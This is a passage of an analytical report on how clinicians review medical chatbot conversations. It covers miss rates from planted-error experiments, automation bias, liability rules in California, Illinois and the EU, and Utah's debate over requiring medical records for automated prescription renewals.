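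Reviewers did do well at finding invented or misremembered facts. These appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes (12.5%) as in those of the early-career doctors (21%) and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (14.3%), and on closer reading the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected them. Such mistakes can be serious. In one case g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder, which typically causes such pain, was less likely. A reviewer can catch this by checking the note against the transcript beside it. Experiments that plant errors better measure how many a reviewer misses, because the researchers know in advance what there is to find.

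### How long sign-off takes

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that a primary care doctor had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. This is one of the few measurements of how long it takes to review a patient-facing chatbot, and it suggests that sign-off takes considerably longer than skimming a transcript. The reviewer has to read the case, edit a note and take responsibility for a decision. g-AMIE's long notes added to the work, and its cases took slightly longer to review than the human groups' cases. Many edits just shortened the notes.

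The 40% saving is also likely to be an upper estimate. Reviewers did not approve the message in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases. If each of those patients then needs a full consultation, the doctor's total time rises from 60% to about 67% of what consultations alone would take, and the saving falls to a third. A service open to everyone would probably save no time, because it would need more than two in three of its reviewed chats to replace a consultation before it saved any.

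The comparison also uses typed consultations, which may be slower than spoken ones. If a typed consultation takes 25 minutes, a review takes 15, as long as an ordinary American appointment.

Vedadi and colleagues caution that their simulation used constructed cases and actors as patients. The way of working also suited the software better than the human interviewers and reviewers, who had no training in it. The human groups' scores are therefore a poor guide to how they treat real patients. Reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. With training and a better screen, they might work faster and edit more usefully. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded this study and the Boston one.

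Sign-off is also used outside research. K Health, the developer of PatientGPT, runs a virtual clinic where a chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. According to Vedadi and colleagues, licensed clinicians review the transcripts and deal directly with the patients, and a physician reviews every prescription before the clinic issues it. Utah's pilots for prescription renewals also begin with full review.

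### Reading messages after the chatbot sends them

In the third form, patients get replies without waiting for a clinician, who must review them by a deadline. An early example was Mo, an assistant that the telehealth company Alan tested in its medical chat service in 2024. Patients could choose to use it for many complaints, though Alan excluded high-risk conversations. The company assigned each conversation to a general practitioner, who had to rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor could edit a reply, or stop Mo and take over. At the end, the doctor read the whole transcript and wrote a summary for the patient.

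A 15-minute deadline requires doctors with time to spare. Suppose rating a reply takes one minute on average and a single doctor handles replies in the order they arrive. In the standard queue model, about 5% of replies miss the deadline if the doctor is busy 80% of the time, and about 22% do at 90%. In real conversations, more replies would probably be late, because a patient who is online sends several messages in quick succession.

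Later projects took different approaches to supervision. Vedadi and colleagues argued in July 2025 that Mo's kind of supervision can grow only as fast as the supply of available clinicians, and they designed g-AMIE so that doctors could review cases when convenient. The Boston study used even closer supervision than Mo's, but for only 100 patients. Hartford HealthCare planned to review every PatientGPT conversation during the pilot and only a sample afterward.

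In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, staff also monitored every response after it was sent and contacted the patient if a response was inappropriate or there was an immediate safety concern, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Vedadi and colleagues add that software helped with the monitoring and that a conversation could reach a clinician within minutes.

The two reasons for contacting a Therabot patient are an inappropriate response from the chatbot and a safety concern. Better software could make inappropriate responses rarer, but a safety concern can arise even if the chatbot answers perfectly, for example when a patient writes about suicide and needs a person to call. Improving the software therefore won't eliminate the need for someone to step in. A count of interventions is also a poor measure of a chatbot's quality unless it separates the two reasons. Brodeur and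 colleagues describe intervention rates in the evaluations of Mo and Therabot as low. That is reassuring about the typical conversation, but a low rate can still mean regular calls to patients in danger if enough people use the service.

### Comparing delay, time and harm prevented

| Form | When the patient gets advice | Clinician time per patient | What the clinician can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
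| Live supervision | At once | The whole chat, plus set-up and debrief | The patient acting on bad advice |
| Sign-off | After approval | About 60% of a text consultation for g-AMIE | The patient seeing bad advice |
| Reading after sending | At once | Reading every message, with a deadline of 15 minutes for Mo | Harm that takes longer than the review |

Suppose a chat lasts 20 minutes and a doctor would need the same time to conduct it. Live supervision then takes more than 20 minutes of a doctor's time, and sign-off takes about 12 minutes at g-AMIE's ratio. Reading the transcript afterwards might take 5 minutes, though rating each reply and writing a summary, as Mo's doctors did, would take longer.

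No one yet knows how much harm each form of review prevents. Neither Google study had a comparison group of patients who used the chatbot without review. The closest evidence is a comparison of g-AMIE's notes before and after editing, which found no reliable improvement. The main purpose of reviewing every conversation is to prevent serious errors, which may be too rare to show up in 60 or 100 cases.

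Until there is better evidence, the choice has to depend on how quickly a mistake could hurt someone. If a chatbot wrongly tells the woman taking Mounjaro to skip a dose and wait, a doctor who reads the message 15 minutes later can still call her, with little harm done. If it tells a man with chest pain to lie down, 15 minutes may be too long, and a live supervisor would be much safer. Under sign-off, he might get no advice while he waits, particularly if the service applies g-AMIE's rules literally, because telling him to go to hospital is individualised advice. A service that relies on sign-off therefore needs an exception that lets the chatbot send people to emergency care without waiting for a doctor's approval.

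## How often reviewing clinicians miss errors, and who answers for the misses

A doctor can read a chatbot's advice, find nothing they think worth changing, and approve it even though it is wrong. Experiments with planted errors measure the miss rate, which is the share of errors that a reviewer sees and accepts.

### Why reviewers approve wrong answers

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who sees a patient has to work out what is wrong, while a reviewer starts with the chatbot's answer, which is usually fluent and plausible, and only has to decide whether to object. If a chatbot has attributed a child's vomiting to a stomach bug, the reviewer will tend to read the rest of the transcript with that diagnosis in mind.

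Attention also falls when errors are rare. A reviewer who has approved 99 sound transcripts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may read it less closely. Improving a chatbot can therefore make its reviewers worse at finding the errors that remain. Price (2026) writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that a growing body of research shows that clinicians are poorly prepared for the burden of checking AI. He also warns, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), that rushed health care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where funding is short.

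More time and attention would not help reviewers catch mistakes that depend on facts missing from the transcript. The woman taking Mounjaro, for example, may not have mentioned that her pain goes through to her back and that she can't stop vomiting. Those symptoms could mean pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that the drug's label warns about. Without those details, advice to skip a dose may look reasonable, and a careful reviewer might approve it. Someone has to ask her another question to find the mistake.

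### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to sign-off on a chatbot's messages and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area handled 18 patient messages. Each came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

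- a typing error in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average a physician missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. One physician corrected all four. Only five flagged the omission in the reply about the child.

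At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft and at most 45% left the draft unedited, so at least four edited each one and still left the error in. A health system therefore can't treat edits as proof that its reviewers are checking the substance. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a lack of edits may mean either that the model was accurate or that the reviewer didn't look hard enough. After reviewing the drafts, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

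The simulation could overstate or understate the miss rate in practice. Mistakes couldn't harm real patients, so the physicians may have been less careful than they are at work. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty, and staying alert is probably harder when errors appear once in a hundred messages. The physicians had a draft for every message, so the study can't show how many of them would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Some of the misses may therefore be ordinary diagnostic mistakes that have little to do with automation bias.

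### Newer experiments

Training in AI use does not seem to be enough to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

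If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. But the comparison group received good advice on all six cases, so part of the gap comes from help the first group didn't get. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

Doctors may also abandon a correct answer after an AI gives them a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an answer and sources from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong,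 the physician gave up the correct answer.

Other kinds of review have gone better. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers of lung tissue slides saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted 12 observations in which a reader adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy as a result. If all 12 came from those 120, about one wrong prediction in ten misled a reader who would otherwise have been right. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, or nearly nine-tenths, after people checked notes produced by speech recognition.

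The difference may depend largely on what the reviewer can check the output against. Someone reading a slide can look at the tissue, and someone correcting a dictated note can compare it with what the speaker said. A clinician reviewing a chatbot usually has only the patient's typed account, which the chatbot's questions have shaped. The lower miss rates are therefore a doubtful guide to how often clinicians miss a chatbot's errors.

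*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors in AI drafts and found 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians used, down from 0.69. Clinicians evidently avoided many of the worst drafts. The researchers had expected obvious flaws to discourage clinicians from using a draft and subtler errors of clinical reasoning to go unnoticed. The count doesn't measure how many errors clinicians corrected before sending.

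### From a miss rate to approved errors

Suppose that one chatbot output in 100 contains a serious error and that reviewers miss 40% of these errors. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 60 of them and approve the other 40 along with the 9,900 sound outputs, so about 4 in every 1,000 approved outputs still carry a serious error. The general formula is

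*share of approved outputs with a serious error = e × m ÷ (1 − e × (1 − m))*

where *e* is the chatbot's error rate and *m* is the miss rate. It assumes that reviewers approve every sound output. With the two-thirds miss rate from Biro's simulation, the result is nearly 7 in 1,000. With a miss rate of one in ten, it is 1 in 1,000.

At 5 minutes per transcript, the reviewers in this example would work for about 14 hours to catch one serious error. Someone reading for 30 hours a week would catch about two and miss one or two. It is hard for reviewers to improve when they see so few errors and might never hear about the ones they missed.

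When errors are rare, the result is close to *e × m*, the chatbot's error rate times the reviewers' miss rate. Halving the error rate then lowers the result as much as halving the miss rate, provided reviewers stay equally alert. The developer mostly controls the error rate, but rules that rely on review put the burden on clinicians.

### The dispute over "clinician in the loop"

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians sign off on an AI system's output, a practice commonly called "clinician in the loop". Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ* in May, that sign-off moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

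Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians already short of time can care for patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex systems.

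A chatbot's reviewer can face the same choice. If the chatbot sends a man with apparent heartburn to the emergency room, a reviewer who changes this to an appointment next week takes on the risk that the man is having a heart attack, while approving the message carries no risk for the reviewer. Fear of liability can lead reviewers to approve overly cautious messages, which fill emergency rooms.

The experiments support the claim that review is an unreliable failsafe. A *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues goes further, describing human oversight of medical AI as more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection (summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, 2026).

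Some people conclude that clinicians should step aside. In an article described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may worsen care, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. There is some evidence for this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right on 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated (87.5%), while physicians with access to CORA got 82.6% of all their answers right.

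These tests supply the facts of the case in writing and score the answer. A patient at home may leave out the most important fact, which a clinician can call to ask about. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) takes AI's results seriously but acknowledges that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Even a mediocre reviewer can help if the chatbot is going to answer anyway. In the worked example, removing the reviewers would raise the number of serious errors reaching patients from 40 to 100 per 10,000.

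That calculation fails if reviewers add as many errors as they remove. They might, since editing worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than it improved. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also cites a study of hospital quality measures in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between AI and human staff. The case for keeping clinicians is therefore strongest where they look for serious errors and contact patients, and weaker where they rewrite acceptable answers.

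Price takes a similar position. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles, with training and continued support, and in the long run to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions for real oversight: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

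### Helping reviewers catch more errors

A health system can measure its own miss rate by mixing test cases into the reviewers' queue. It writes transcripts with known serious errors, makes them look like real ones and records how many the reviewers approve. The software must stop these cases from reaching a real patient or medical record. If one transcript in 50 is a test, a reviewer who reads 360 a week sees about seven and spends 2% of their time on them. After seven weeks the reviewer has seen about 50. If they missed 20, their true miss rate is probably between 28% and 54%. That range is narrow enough to show a serious problem but too wide to rank reviewers against each other.

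Test cases also make errors less rare and give reviewers the feedback they otherwise lack. Both should help reviewers stay attentive, but none of the experiments described here tested this. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, particularly if one person writes them all.

Showing evidence on the review screen is a natural remedy, and g-AMIE's screen put the transcript beside the note for this reason. But a source that seems relevant can make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. *AI Consilium* cites an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not cancel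 the effect of biased AI advice.

Evidence about the patient may be more useful than references that support the AI's answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a screen that places charts of a patient's readings beside the sentences they explain. Three physicians who used it to review 24 reports found the text easy to check and changed about 8% of it. They reported no significant time saving because they felt obliged to verify everything, which Zhang and colleagues call an accountability paradox. The drafts contained no safety-critical errors, so the pilot didn't test whether the screen helps physicians catch them.

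In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI how to revise a draft took less effort than editing it directly, but it introduced errors. A service that lets reviewers revise drafts this way should make them read the new version.

A warning can direct clinicians' attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, in which three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This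 is the most direct evidence here that a remedy works, but the trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A green light would also be falsely reassuring if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Caps on daily load address fatigue and hurried reading, but they require more clinicians. Limiting reviewers to 20 hours of reading a week instead of 30 would raise the number of clinicians Doctronic needs from 833 to 1,250. A cap is also unlikely to be enough, because the physicians in Biro's simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts when they had only 18 messages to handle.

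A second reader doubles the clinician time, and the benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. If each misses 40% of errors independently, together they miss only 16%. But some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a miss rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 70%. Each reader still misses 40% on average, but together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. A second reader with different information, such as a pharmacist with the prescription record, may therefore add more than another doctor who reads the same transcript. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the overlap between clinicians' and language models' errors, drawing on earlier theory about coincident errors in separately written versions of software.

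### What the law attaches to review

Clinicians are legally responsible for messages under their name, as The Hastings Center notes. But to win a malpractice claim in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and caused harm by doing so. A court would probably find that a doctor who signs off on advice for a particular patient owes that patient a duty. It is less clear whether a clinician who reads a sample of transcripts to assess the product owes one, especially if they never read the injured patient's conversation.

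If most competent doctors would have missed an error, the doctor who approved it may not have been negligent, and the patient may have to claim against someone else. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that health care organisations may share liability if they deploy untested tools, train staff poorly or arrange too little oversight, and that developers can be liable for a flawed system. It adds that guidance is needed on how to divide responsibility. Insurance may not cover a missed error, since Zhang and colleagues cite a report that malpractice policies often exclude incidents involving AI. A clinician who agrees to review a chatbot should therefore ask in writing who pays if an error is missed.

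European law puts more of the duty on the organisation. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says facilities must assign qualified people to oversee each high-risk AI system, with the authority and technical means to change it or switch it off. The guide lists automation bias among the problems that oversight must address. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

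California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. As enacted, it requires a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout.

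The exemption sets no standard for the quality of that review. A physician who read the reply about the child with ketoacidosis and sent it unchanged would apparently qualify, and the parent would not be told that AI had written it. A disclaimer would have given the parent a reason to seek a second opinion. If clinicians read a chatbot's transcripts only afterwards, its messages would presumably still need the disclaimer, because nobody has reviewed them when the patient sees them.

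In Illinois, a therapist's review makes some uses of AI lawful but not others. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. As enacted, it lets therapists use AI to draft treatment plans or recommendations if they review and approve them. It forbids them to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and it makes no exception for supervised conversations. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Offering a service like Therabot as therapy in Illinois would therefore probably be unlawful, even if staff read every message. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company may try to avoid the ban by changing how it describes its chatbot.

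## Restricting use to known patients

Reviewers miss some errors because the patient left out an important fact. An organisation that already treats the patient may have that fact on file. If the organisation limits the chatbot to its own patients, the chatbot can use their records, clinicians have fewer transcripts to read, and staff can telephone someone who has received bad advice. However, people without a doctor can't use the chatbot.

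### Four grades of "known"

Identity verification confirms who the user is. Hartford HealthCare, for instance, requires it of anyone who registers online for its patient portal. An existing prescription shows that a clinician once judged a drug suitable for that person. An accessible medical record adds diagnoses and test results, and an established relationship means that the clinic already treats the patient.

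| Grade | What the chatbot can check | What a clinician can check or do |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Age, home state | Telephone the right person |
| Existing prescription | Drug, dose, dates of past refills | Compare the request with the earlier prescription |
| Accessible medical record | Diagnoses, test results, allergies, recent visits | Read the transcript against the patient's history |
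| Established relationship | Usually the clinic's own record | Call the patient in, examine them, ask a colleague who knows them |

A service can have a relationship with a patient without having much of their medical history, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who joined a clinic last week has a relationship with it but almost no record there. In Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for people the company may never have treated. Users confirm that they are in the state, and the software reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

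### How restriction helps

About 32% of US adults turn to AI chatbots for health information or advice, according to a March 2026 poll cited in the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). If the same share of a practice's 40,000 adult patients each started one conversation a month with its chatbot, clinicians would have about 2,950 transcripts a week to review. Reading them all at 5 minutes each would take about eight clinicians, each reading for 30 hours a week. If the practice opened the chatbot to a state with 3 million adults who used it at the same rate, reading every transcript would take about 615 clinicians.

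Eight readers is still a lot for a practice that might have 20 doctors, but it could probably find the 12 hours a week needed to read one transcript in 20. Its patient list also limits how much chatbot traffic can grow, whereas traffic at an open service like Doctronic can multiply within a year. Large health systems benefit less from this limit. Atlantic Health (2026) says it serves 14 New Jersey counties and 7.5 million people. If a tenth of them were enrolled patients, reading every transcript would take more than 150 clinicians.

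The patient's history can change whether advice is safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 health conversations. A language model scored the safety of each conversation in isolation, then again with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier ones. Roughly one in five conversations was high-risk in the first scoring, and adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe were scored unsafe for that user once the profile was added. Fitness advice moved from among the safest categories to among the riskiest when the scoring took users' conditions into account.

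No clinician checked these scores, and asking a model whether advice suits someone with a list of health problems may make it more likely to find fault. The profiles also came from chats, so the study doesn't directly test the value of a medical record. But it suggests that a clinician who reads one transcript without the patient's history could approve a lot of unsuitable advice.

Some chatbots make good use of a patient's record. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing health agents, GPT-5.5 declined a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, which such drugs can worsen. Another model, Sonnet 5, declined a request for the opioid oxycodone because the record showed the patient was taking buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction.

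A clinic can also act on what a reviewer finds, because it has the patient's phone number and can offer an appointment. Nadkarni of Mount Sinai told Palmer that this makes a health system's chatbot structurally safer than one with no backup.

A clinic already owes its patients a duty of care, although a court might have to decide whether that duty covers the chatbot's answers. A company that has never treated the user can try to disclaim any duty. Doctronic's terms of service said that its services created no doctor–patient relationship and the company could not be liable for malpractice. They also capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the renewal pilot, proposed in May that none of these terms should apply to renewals.

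### Chatbots for enrolled patients

Several American health systems now offer chatbots through their patient portals. Hartford and Atlantic use PatientGPT, and the other three in the table use Epic's Emmie.

| Health system | Who can use the chatbot | What it can see | What clinicians can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford HealthCare | Adult patients in Connecticut | Medical record | Summaries, plus a daily sample for reviewers |
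| Atlantic Health | Portal users, in a gradual rollout | Medical record | Not stated at launch |
| Sutter Health | All patients who sign in | What the patient can see in Sutter's chart | No chats |
| Reid Health | Portal users who switch on preview features | Medical record | No transcripts, according to Epic |
| Community Health Network | Portal users | What the patient can see in the chart | No transcripts, according to Epic |

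Reid Health (2026) tested the assistant Emmie on its employees before offering it to patients in May, in English only. Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a page of questions and answers for patients, says that the assistant gives no personalised medical advice and cannot send messages to the care team. It adds that chats are not part of the legal medical record and that a patient's provider won't see them. Sutter therefore knows who its users are but gives up much of the safety benefit of knowing. If Emmie wrongly reassures a patient, her doctor could call to correct the mistake but won't have seen the chat. Patients can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but someone who believes a wrong answer is unlikely to mark it down.

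Hartford has released the most safety results. When researchers tried to make PatientGPT fail, it did so in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, according to Palmer. Its errors included underestimating urgent symptoms and inventing clinical details. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist, told Palmer that this rate is not abnormal for this kind of test, but is hard to interpret because Hartford's study didn't specify the scenarios. A pilot of 400 real conversations then found no apparent safety issues, according to K Health's founder Ran Shaul. If that count is right, the true rate of such issues could still be as high as 0.75%, which would mean 22 a week at the practice with 2,950 weekly conversations.

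The results reported for Emmie are mostly administrative. At Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, it cut billing-related messages to customer service by 58%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart*. Patients of Ochsner Health in New Orleans used it to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments, which saved nearly 750 hours of staff time, or about three minutes per appointment. That saving is useful, but it doesn't show whether Emmie's answers to health questions are safe.

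### What the clinic still doesn't know

A clinic's record can leave out care that the patient received elsewhere. Sutter says that Emmie can't currently read charts from other organisations, even those linked to the patient's Sutter account. A patient whose cardiologist works elsewhere may therefore get an answer that doesn't account for a heart condition. Other services retrieve records through health information exchanges, which are networks for sharing records between organisations, but Palmer notes that completeness depends on how many of a patient's providers take part. Elliot Cohen, a co-founder of the digital health company General Medicine, said that retrieved records had sometimes contained diagnoses patients didn't know about.

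The record may also belong to the wrong person. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, only 46% to 64% of health conversations clearly concerned the user's own health. Women asked on behalf of a dependent in 6% to 11% of their health conversations in Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria, and in 3% in India. If a mother asks about her son's rash from her own account, the chatbot may have her allergies on file and not his. Sutter's Emmie can help with another person's chart if the user has permission to see it, but this solves the problem only for parents who have set up that access and switch to the child's account.

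Known patients also raise unexpected problems. Two patients in the Boston study of AMIE did so after passing its screening. A complete record may not help the chatbot respond well. In *PatientAgentBench*, the most common safety failing was that agents recognised suicidal thoughts but didn't give a crisis line number.

### Utah's decision on medical records

Utah had to decide how much information a service must have about someone before it renews a prescription. Under a January 2026 agreement, Doctronic's software can renew a drug a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can check a Surescripts dispensing record, which shows the drugs pharmacies have supplied. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members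 signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

On 6 May the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued a memorandum on whether Doctronic should also need the patient's medical record from a traditional provider. The memorandum calls a dispensing record a "fill record" and a medical record a "clinical narrative". It lists what the narrative may add:

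- recent test results, such as kidney function, which matters for metformin (a diabetes drug) and some blood pressure drugs
- blood pressure and heart rate, which may show that a drug now lowers them too far
- conditions the patient may not volunteer, such as pregnancy, or bipolar disorder in someone renewing an antidepressant
- allergies and bad reactions, including one after a single dose
- notes from a hospital or specialist who has since stopped or changed the drug
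- a clinician's concerns, for example that the patient isn't taking the drug or is passing it on

The Office points out that many renewals already happen without this information. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they usually can't see. In conventional primary care, a covering clinician often approves requests from a queue without looking closely at recent results. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug if they can't reach the prescriber. Utah's rule allows 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed.

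The memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons are imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's pilot concerns chronic disease, where changes over time matter most and a missing record is most harmful.

The Office considered three options:

- **Record required.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a record.
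- **Record encouraged.** On the first or second visit, Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment. If the patient declined, it would log a reason, such as privacy, a technical problem or having no previous provider.
- **No change.** The pilot would continue on its existing terms.

It recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records, for three reasons. First, a requirement would add little safety. The list of about 190 eligible drugs already left out controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and physicians were reviewing every renewal in the pilot's first phase. Second, patients who declined would be in a similar position to people who renew through several existing channels. Third, the pilot would produce evidence about automated renewal, and the logged refusals would show what stops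 patients from sharing records.

The memorandum also weighs the harm of missed medication, which it links to an estimated 125,000 US deaths a year. That harm is a good reason to make renewals easier, but the lack of an automated renewal service can't explain most of those deaths.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Physicians review every renewal only in the first phase, and the record would matter more once they stopped. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that even in the first phase, physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9% of the cases where the software recommended renewal.

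Later in the memorandum, the Office recommended strictly requiring part of the record for several of the remaining drugs, which also undercuts the claim that these drugs hardly need one. The blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel would need current laboratory values on file before release, screening questions about bleeding and regular physician visits. The diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Long-term use of the steroid prednisone would need a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, would come off the list.

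Undated slides from the State of Utah list "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the pilot's enhancements, but do not specify what Doctronic must now do.

### The case for a strict requirement

The Licensing Board argued that a renewal is a fresh clinical decision, in which someone must check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the drug still works. "There is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization," it wrote, as quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it. The American College of Physicians urged the board to press for strong safeguards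 and physician oversight.

Most of these objections are about removing the physician, which is separate from requiring a record. A physician who sees only a list of dispensed drugs can't tell that a patient's kidneys are failing either. The best argument for a strict record requirement is that asking patients questions can't reveal facts they don't know, and failing kidneys often cause no symptoms at first. Patients who decline to share their records may also be riskier than average, because someone whose doctor wanted to stop a drug has a motive to withhold that doctor's notes and could give privacy as the reason.

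### The people shut out

The memorandum's main objection to requiring a record is that many adults have no primary care provider. It cites national estimates of 9.7% from a federal survey and about 25% from the health research organisation KFF, and a 2023 estimate of 22.1% for Utah.

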